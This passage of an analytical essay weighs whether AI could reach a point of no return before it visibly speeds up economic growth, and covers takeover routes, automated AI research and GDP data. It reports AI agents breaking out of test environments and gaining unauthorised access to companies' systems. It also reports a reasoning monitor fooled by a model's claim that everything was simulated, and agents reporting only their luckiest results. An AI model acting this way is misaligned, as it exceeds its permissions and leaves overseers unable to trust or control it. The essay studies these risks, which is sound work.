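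These forecasts give dates but don't settle the order. World output is growing far more slowly than the 19 percent a year needed to double it in four years, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first. Christiano's estimate therefore implies a substantial chance of the sequence that he argued in his 2018 essay was less likely. But on the same estimate, superintelligence probably won't arrive within the year. If it takes another ten years, the economy has time to accelerate first. Whether it does depends on how useful the weaker systems are and how freely people can use them.

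## Does a catastrophe need fewer skills than running an economy?

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff rests on the assumption that weaker versions of a dangerous system would be useful enough to speed up growth. In 2020 Kokotajlo objected that growth and catastrophe may require different skills. A system that was outstanding at planning and persuasion might be able to take control of a government. Doubling the growth of the world economy might also require machines that can repair boilers, nurse patients and pick fruit. If the dangerous skills are easier to build, or take effect sooner, the point of no return could pass while growth is still ordinary.

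### One expensive system or millions of cheap ones

New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Faster growth would require machines to be cheaper than people in millions of jobs, but a single system might be enough to become the power behind a political faction. Kokotajlo imagines one that costs a million dollars a day to run, which a large company or a government could afford. In another of his scenarios, human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. To compete with a bookkeeper paid $30 an hour, its cost would have to fall more than 300-fold. That would take about two and a half years if the cost fell tenfold each year, and more than eight if it halved each year. This argument that danger could come first is weaker if capable systems are cheap to run from the start, as most language models have been.

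Economic growth may also respond to AI more slowly than politics does. Firms have to design products, build factories and compete with established rivals, which could take years, whereas some wars and many political struggles end sooner. Kokotajlo adds that an AI would only need to neutralise the people trying to stop it, which it could do without defeating an army, for example by persuading officials that a faulty safety method had worked. That might not be hard if many respected people already believed the method had worked.

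Some of his routes don't involve an agent. A company or government that dismissed the risk could use AI tools to win the public argument. Persuasive AI could damage public debate so badly that people could no longer deal with the problem. Rival powers might also keep their best AI secret, so growth would stay ordinary even though the technology to raise it existed.

Kokotajlo also suggests that destroying the world may be easier than enriching it. He wrote that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth. The claim about existential catastrophe looks overstated. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND reports his team's conclusion that some people would probably survive even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. But a nuclear war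 would still be a catastrophe, and several governments could already start one, though none of them knows how to make the world economy grow by 10 percent a year.

### The European conquests

Kokotajlo uses the growth of European empires as a historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. Growth in world output didn't rise sharply until around 1850. He thinks people elsewhere had largely passed a point of no return by 1700, because European dominance had become very hard to prevent.

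The example does show that a group can gain enormous power from better technology without any rise in world growth, but much of the European conquest came during or after the acceleration in growth. In 1700 Europeans held little of India beyond trading posts and almost none of the African interior. Britain conquered most of India between 1757 and 1849, and European states took most of Africa after 1880, when industrial growth was well under way.

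The conquerors also had advantages that an AI might lack. Hernán Cortés took only two years to conquer Mexico, but he had thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. His soldiers could live on local food, while an AI needs chips and electricity. The conquests also had visible economic effects long before growth rose, as silver and new crops changed trade across the world. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the analogy and claims only that danger before growth would be consistent with history.

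### Gains need most links, harm needs one

Jones reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of weak links, the essential tasks that limit how much an economy can produce. Machines must take over nearly all of these tasks before they bring large benefits, but someone can do great harm by disrupting just one. His example is an AI better than any person at software engineering, which a criminal could use to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

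In the production function from the second section, disrupting one task can lower output much more than improving it raises output. In an economy with twenty equally important tasks and σ at 0.5, making one task ten times as productive raises total output by about 5 percent, while cutting that task's output to a tenth lowers total output by 31 percent.

But people can repair damage, and if the damaged task recovered after a month, output for the year would be less than 3 percent lower. An attack would bring about the point of no return only if it destroyed something people couldn't restore, or left them unable to regain control of it. Jones gives a good reason to expect some harm before large benefits, but most harm of this kind would fall far short of a catastrophe.

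In his slides, Jones separates the danger of bad actors using AI as a weapon from the danger of AI as an "alien intelligence", which he compares to a spaceship near Pluto on its way to Earth. The hacking example is misuse, which probably requires fewer AI skills than an agent would need to cause a catastrophe alone. A criminal already has a motive, money and a pair of hands, and needs AI only for what he can't do himself. An agent acting alone would have to do everything or find people to help.

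### A toy case

Suppose AI becomes able to do the economy's tasks one at a time, in random order, and a route to catastrophe needs five given tasks. When AI can do half of all tasks, the chance that it can do those five is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent. If there are twenty separate routes that have no tasks in common, the chance that at least one is open is

1 − (1 − 1/32)²⁰,

or about 47 percent.

| Tasks AI can do | One given route is open | At least one of twenty routes is open | Largest possible rise in output, for σ from 0.3 to 0.5 |
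|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 5% | 17% to 43% |
| 50% | 3% | 47% | 35% to 100% |
| 70% | 17% | 97% | 68% to 233% |
| 90% | 59% | almost certain | 168% to 900% |

The last column uses the earlier formula for tasks that machines can do without limit. It weights tasks by cost and assumes that firms use AI for everything it can do.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that there are many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so growth should speed up first. He replies that faster growth would require machines to take over an unusually large share of tasks, say 30 percent, and that by then they might well be able to do every task that some route to catastrophe requires. In the toy case, where each route requires five tasks, the chance of that is only 5 percent with twenty routes and reaches 50 percent with about 285. But if each route required only two tasks, the chance with twenty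 routes would be 85 percent. His reply therefore depends on how few tasks the shortest routes require, which nobody knows.

Even when a route to catastrophe opens early, the danger may not come before growth. By the time AI could do half of all tasks, output could be at least a third higher, which would be hard to miss. Growth would look ordinary only if firms were slow to adopt AI.

AI also probably won't learn skills in a random order. It learned to write software before it learned to fix plumbing. A route to catastrophe that needed only computer skills could become possible once AI could do all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP. A route that also needed skilled manual work might remain impossible until robots were good enough, even if AI had been able to do the other four tasks for years.

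The routes probably share some tasks. Many of them might require an AI to work for months without arousing suspicion, for example. If all twenty routes had four of their five tasks in common, the chance that any was open at the halfway point would fall from 47 to 6 percent. If the routes were separate but human accomplices could do two of the five tasks on each, the chance would rise from 47 to 93 percent.

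### Attackers have opponents

The toy case covers only whether AI can do each task. An attack also has to work from beginning to end, so a small error rate at each step can ruin a long plan, just as it can ruin a long job in business. A firm can discard failed attempts and try again, but an attacker can do so only if nobody notices the failures.

Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt. If defenders notice none of the failures, twenty attempts give the attacker an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If defenders notice half of the failures and shut the attacker down the first time they notice one, the chance falls to 18 percent, and further attempts would barely raise it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how well defenders detect failed attacks.

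Defenders have AI too, and some of them control the systems that attackers want to use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company's staff disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biology. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI (Smith 2025). These cases involved people misusing AI, not agents acting on their own. They include only the attempts that Anthropic caught, so we can't infer from them how many others succeeded.

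### A trial with laboratory novices

Biology is the field where people worry most about AI giving a malicious person skills they lack. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the rest could use only the internet.

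Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI seemed to help more with single steps. In the cell-culture task, 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it.

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.6 times.

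Computer-based tests had suggested that AI would help much more. According to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, one 2025 model beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it.

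One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work requires practical knowledge that people can't get from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. But bad advice also contributed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A new trial might therefore find a larger benefit, and the old result is weak evidence about what AI can do now.

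Even so, a real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did each task separately rather than as part of one project. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because laboratory skill is only part of what an attacker needs.

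Automation may eventually remove some of the practical barrier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and operate the equipment, but people built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. A malicious person with access to such a laboratory might need less skill, but an agent acting alone would still need human staff.

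### Agents that broke into real systems

The clearest evidence about agents comes from computer security. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. In August Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another company. A testing partner's mistake had given the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which testers gave Claude internet access on purpose but it took actions they had not authorised, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

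Anthropic later found a fourth incident in its own tests and published a detailed assessment. In all four, the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and kept pursuing the exercise even when this could do harm. When Anthropic recreated the most serious case as a simulation, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

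Agents could therefore break into real companies while AI's effect on national productivity was still small. That supports Kokotajlo's claim that some dangerous skills can arrive before large economic effects. But taking control of a country would require far more than breaking into a company. The models were running without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, in exercises where they had been told to attack something. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. The incidents are good evidence that the models were capable and reckless, but little evidence that they were inclined to seize power.

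The incidents also show that detection can be unreliable. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic's staff didn't find it until August. In later tests, monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

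### Could AI survive without people?

An agent that took power would also have to keep itself running. AI Impacts points out that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants it depends on. Vermeer's analysis lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the intent to do so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. His team thought this would be extremely hard but not impossible.

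In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone based on the last of these. AI is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Machines would have to mine raw materials, make chips, build power stations and repair everything that broke, including themselves. Cotra thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

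Timothy Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, expects it to take much longer. In his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. Six years before the debate, he saw delivery robots working well on a university campus, and they still aren't everywhere. Robots would also need to be cheap, durable and easy to repair, and no machine yet handles objects as well as a human hand.

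Chip factories are another obstacle, because much of the knowledge needed to run them isn't written down. Lee suspects that if everyone in the industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it's profitable, and that very capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks software limits robots more than hardware does. If so, robots could improve as quickly as other AI, although someone would still have to build millions of them.

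If extinction requires AI to be self-sufficient, it probably comes after broad automation. Machines that could run mines, power grids and chip factories unaided could do a large part of the world's other work too. Cotra's milestone also requires the machines to be in place, so people would see the factories and robots being built. The main exception, which Cotra doesn't rule out, is that a superintelligent system develops tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which could let it bypass most of the industrial economy.

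### If people cooperate

An AI could take control long before it could do without people. Dictators rely on other people to grow their food and run their power stations, and Cotra thinks it plausible that AI could hold power while people still did essential physical work. Engineers might keep working because they were paid, were afraid, or didn't know who was in charge. The AI would then need to be good at persuasion, deception and organisation, but it wouldn't need robots to do the physical work.

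In a reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI that had taken control could spend decades becoming self-sufficient, because people would probably never regain control. On this view, the point of no return depends on the skills needed to take and keep control, and it could come long before machines were able to run the economy.

At present, a very large number of people would have to cooperate. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Lee can imagine a society in which AI makes the decisions and directs people through cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks this would also take tens of millions of people, because the jobs are scattered around the world. For example, if the AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine.

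If an AI still needed many human workers, those workers would have a great deal of power, since they could strike or cut off the electricity. But they would have to realise what was happening and act together, which a capable AI would try to prevent. As automation spreads, fewer workers are essential. Cotra points out that once only thousands or hundreds of people are essential, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough. More automation would therefore make a takeover easier to sustain, though the economic change would also be easier to see.

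Holden Karnofsky describes a different route on his blog, Cold Takes. AI systems no more capable than people could outnumber them and control more resources, and could then take over if they acted together. Each system would need much less skill than Kokotajlo's single mastermind would need. But running so many copies would take a vast number of chips and power stations, and companies would hardly pay for them unless the AI was doing a great deal of useful work, so this kind of takeover would probably come after an economic boom.

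## Could AI research be automated before other work?

A takeover by vast numbers of ordinary AI workers would probably follow an economic boom, but a takeover might require much less automation if it happened inside the AI companies. AI researchers work almost entirely on computers, their employers can afford to spend heavily on replacing them, and their field is tiny. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), put spending on AI software research at about $20 billion a year, roughly 0.02 percent of world output, so machines could have taken over all of that work without visibly affecting growth.

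*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the feedback loop that people worry about in AI research and development. As AI systems get better at AI research, they add to the research workforce, which then produces still better systems. If the loop ran fast enough, a company might go from useful research assistants to very capable general agents within a year, while most other firms were still testing older products. Forethought's silent intelligence explosion could happen this way, but only if AI research is easier to automate than most work, the loop keeps speeding up, and the resulting systems are good at much more than AI research.

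### Davidson's estimates

Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them as well as a professional. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much "effective compute", meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. That increase would take almost six years if effective compute grew fivefold every year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold every year.

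He also made the estimate for tasks in AI research alone. All the figures assume that AGI arrives by 2100.

| Time from 20% to 100% | Chance, for cognitive tasks in the world economy | Chance, for tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | – |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Davidson expected AI to become able to do AI research before it could do most other work. He thought that by the time AI could do a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks, it might already be doing 40 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research and making that research progress 1.8 times as fast. The transition therefore looks slower when measured from the point at which AI can do a fifth of AI research, because that point comes earlier. People who started preparing only when AI could do a fifth of all cognitive tasks would probably have less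 time than if they had started at that earlier point.

These estimates are about what AI could do. Davidson thought AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of tasks to more than 95 percent, but that actual use would take about ten years to rise by the same amount if developers kept AI under control. Even so, he gave only a 15 percent chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it was adding $3 trillion a year to the economy. Adding that much would require automating only about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, and he expected AI to be able to do at least 60 percent of them before it could take over.

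$3 trillion was only about 3 percent of world output, or roughly one year of ordinary growth. If that amount built up over several years, growth might never look unusual. So even if Davidson's likelier outcome came true, there might be no clear economic warning.

### The case that broad automation comes first

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will disrupt ordinary jobs on a large scale before it transforms research. They expect the change to be "diffuse and salient", meaning that it would spread across most of the economy and everyone would notice it.

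They first argue that research contributes little to growth. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute about 0.4 points of that to research, half of it private and half public, and roughly half of the 1.9 points to workers having more and better equipment. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A company looking for the most profitable work to automate would therefore look mainly outside research.

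This is good evidence about where AI will make money but weak evidence about whether broad automation or dangerous AI agents will come first, because a field can add very little to GDP and still produce the first dangerous system. Critics of the article also point out that governments competing for power may care more about research on AI, chips and weapons than about the size of the whole economy.

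Erdil and Barnett then argue that research takes a wider range of skills than people assume. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks on an official list for medical scientists needed abstract reasoning alone, and only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. Much of the rest involves preparing tissue samples, operating laboratory equipment or directing long studies. They also had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks in 12 research occupations, and again found that much of the work requires physical presence or skilled use of a computer. They conclude that by the time AI can do all of this, it will have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

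Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, though, because AI researchers don't prepare tissue samples or handle toxic materials. Critics give several other reasons why AI companies might automate their own research early. Regulators restrict AI research less than medicine or law. The companies understand the work and have records of how their staff did it. One excellent idea can also make up for many bad ones in research, while a single mistake in surgery can be fatal.

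Another reason is that AI researchers earn so much that an agent far too expensive for an accounts office can already be worth paying for in an AI laboratory. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay. The top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. By November the highest figure was $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

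Erdil and Barnett argue more convincingly that even AI research requires keeping a long project on course and working with other people. A system that could do this could probably do many office jobs too. But its developer could use it for AI research as soon as training finished, while other firms might need years to adopt it.

Their best argument is that ideas for better algorithms must be tested, and testing requires chips. Erdil and Barnett note that the computing power used for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that software progress depends partly on experiments. If progress depended only on researchers' effort, they would consider an explosion driven by software alone about as likely as not. But if researchers and experiments are no easier to substitute for each other than labour and capital in American manufacturing,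 where one study estimates the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 0.7, they think the explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

The formula from the second section gives a similar answer. If researchers and experiments each make up half of costs and σ is 0.7, an unlimited supply of free researchers would make research only about five times as productive. To go further, companies would need more chips, and people would see the factories and power stations being built. Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. Even a fivefold speed-up would fit five years of progress into one, which might be enough to produce a dangerous system.

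### When the loop becomes explosive

Research tends to get harder as people make the easy discoveries, so a feedback loop can also fade. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. In the model, automating research strengthens two loops. In the technological loop, better software might help people design better chips, which help them write better software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of new discoveries.

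In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Five percent is not broad automation, so the result supports the idea that research could be automated first. But the six years begin only once machines do all software research, which they are far from doing.

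Growth can also meet the condition for an explosion long before anyone would notice. Suppose a technology's level is *A*, starting at 1, and its growth rate is *g*₀ × *A*^ε. If ε is above zero, growth speeds up as the technology improves, and after *t* years the growth rate is

*g*₀ / (1 − ε × *g*₀ × *t*).

This becomes infinite after 1/(ε × *g*₀) years, and the growth rate first doubles halfway to that point. The table compares something that starts out growing at 2 percent a year, like a rich economy, with something that starts out doubling every year, as AI software might.

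| Rise in the growth rate each time the level doubles | Years until the growth rate doubles, starting at 2% a year | Years until the growth rate doubles, starting at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (ε = 0.2) | 125 | 3.6 |
| 41% (ε = 0.5) | 50 | 1.4 |
| 100% (ε = 1) | 25 | 0.7 |

Growth is explosive in every row, but where it starts slowly, it looks ordinary for decades. The comparison is crude, because fast progress in AI would eventually speed up the rest of the economy. But adoption delays and weak links would hold back that effect, so AI software could improve explosively for some years while GDP grew at its usual rate.

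In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), whether self-improvement becomes explosive depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next compared with how fast research gets harder, not on AI reaching a particular level of skill. If each gain led to another 80 percent as large, the gains would add up to five times the first one. If the figure were 120 percent, the gains would keep growing until research became too difficult. Companies that share their improvements can set off an explosion together even if none of them could do it alone.

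More copies of a weak researcher may not be enough either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, under a standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, whose work led to OpenAI's GPT models. This is implausible, so the paper separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. AI researchers that need less computing power would speed up only the tasks they can already do.

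### What AI agents can do in research

The AI researchers interviewed in *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and so far they have been right.

To track the change more closely, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories. O*NET is the American database of occupations, but its descriptions of research tasks are too vague to show what AI has taken over. Epoch AI's researchers used their own judgement to rate each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. Nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over to start an intelligence explosion.

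In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Pogorelec reports that its agents worked 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human work, but this measures effort, and an agent's day of work may be worth much less than a person's. Fortune (2026) reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and researchers rarely assigned agents high-level planning.

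Udinmwen reports that by November, agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Their abilities were uneven even within engineering, where they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only about 25 percent of difficult coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on whole research projects, using what they call a "shadow evaluation". They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each paper, an agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

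The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. But on a scale of 1 to 6, the papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas, much like the human researchers', and dropped them after tests too small to show anything. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their AI budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than changing their approach.

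Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. But a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports a more positive result. A paper produced entirely by a system called The AI Scientist passed the first round of review at a conference workshop. The workshop accepted 70 percent of papers, so this was a much easier test.

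In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported a test with a more objective score. Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 15 percent of the published method's gains once Owen and Bye allowed for how much it slowed training. Both models repeated nearly identical runs and reported the luckiest results, so a person would have to check everything they claimed. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still fell short of its results, which suggests that carrying out an idea is difficult as well as having one. But Owen and Bye found that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have done, so these failures may not last long.

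### Has AI research already sped up?

Despite these failures, AI may already have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, surveys and interviews with staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from increasing over the next year.

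Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

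Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of the overall pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Progress comes partly from more computing power, which AI hasn't sped up, so software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of the amount of work, so researchers would need to get four to nine times as much done. Cotra's rough guess for today is higher, at ten times as much, because the easy discoveries run out sooner. Cotra's naive extrapolation of this trend leads to superintelligence within a year.

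A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with the tests of open-ended research, because it requires the work people still do to take no more than a tenth of the time all the work used to take, however fast the agents are. One possible explanation is that improving a model is mostly engineering with a clear measure of success, which agents do well. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that agents can bring rapid progress on such tasks, including making existing systems more efficient, but doubt that this will lead to explosive progress. They acknowledge that they have long been sceptical about self-improving AI. Another possible explanation is that the true speed-up is closer to 1.4 than to 2, in which case researchers need not be nearly ten times as productive.

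Even the lower figure supports part of the case that dangerous general agents will arrive before broad automation. AI has probably sped up research noticeably at one leading company, while its effect on national productivity is still small.

### Practice in the real economy

Even fully automated AI research might not produce general agents. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and an AI in an isolated laboratory has little besides software to practise on. The internet contains actual code, but for most other work it contains only descriptions. On Reed's view, learning to negotiate from descriptions is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. An isolated AI could keep improving its test scores without getting better at real work.

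Reed argues that even if AI could learn from fewer examples, as people do, this wouldn't help where no examples exist. Simulations might supply them, but a laboratory can't tell whether success in a simulation would carry over to the real world, and nobody knows what customers will want until they choose. AI might also learn on the job after leaving the laboratory, but Reed doubts that developers could find a good method for this without a wide variety of real problems to test it on.

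If Reed is right, firms will have to use AI widely before it becomes generally capable, and people will have time to notice. But people learn new jobs without having practised them first, so a general ability to learn is possible, and researchers might develop one using games, puzzles and software. Practice also requires variety more than scale, so an AI company could learn a lot from trials in a thousand firms, or from businesses it set up itself, without any visible effect on GDP.

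Reed's argument also applies least to hacking and AI research. Both consist largely of working with software, where a system can get plenty of practice, so it might become dangerously good at them while still unable to run a café.

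## How far has the economy followed AI capabilities so far?

During 2026 AI became able to do many kinds of work that it could not do a year earlier, while American output and productivity grew at rates that were normal in most recent decades. Much of AI's effect on growth so far has come from building data centres rather than from people using AI. Economists disagree about whether AI has reduced employment among young people.

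### What AI can do

The test in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is closer to ordinary paid work than most. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, such as product animations, architectural drawings and small video games. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects on which the judges think the agent's work is at least as good.

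In October 2025 the best agent on the index scored 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index includes only work that a client can hand over as files, and leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client, working in a team or being somewhere in person.

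An agent that scores well below 100 percent can still save a client money. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, an agent's attempt costs $20 and checking the result costs $50. A client who tries the agent first, and hires the freelancer whenever it fails, pays on average $70 plus $500 times the chance of failure. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, that is $558, more than the freelancer alone would charge. At 21 percent it is $465, and at 41.3 percent it is $364. With these invented prices, the client breaks even at 14 percent, a level that agents probably reached only in 2026.

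AI's most impressive results are in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes another AI-generated proof, from November, which settled how quickly the number of steps needed to multiply two large matrices grows with their size.

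These results are evidence of extraordinary ability, but even one a day would barely affect GDP. The Millennium Prize is $1 million, about what the American economy produces in a second.

### Building AI and using it

The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, up from a first estimate of 3.4 percent. Output therefore rose by about 1.1 percent in three months.

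This is fast but not remarkable for a single quarter. Growth has averaged 3.1 percent since 1947 (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026). It also reached 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 but was down to 0.2 percent two quarters later (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). In late November 2026, forecasters expected 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter (Chinn, *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, 2026).

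AI can raise output in two ways. Companies can build data centres and fill them with chips, or people can use AI to produce more per hour of work. Building adds to growth only while spending keeps rising. If companies spend $100 billion on data centres one year and $150 billion the next, the extra $50 billion counts as growth, but spending $150 billion again in the third year adds no further growth. But a firm that has learned to do its work in fewer hours stays more productive.

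Business investment rose at a rate of 12.7 percent in the first estimate, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment rose at 37.4 percent (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes almost all of the growth in investment to AI.

But much of the equipment came from abroad. GDP covers only domestic production, so when an American company buys $100 million of Taiwanese servers, statisticians add the purchase to investment and then subtract it as an import. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips took away.

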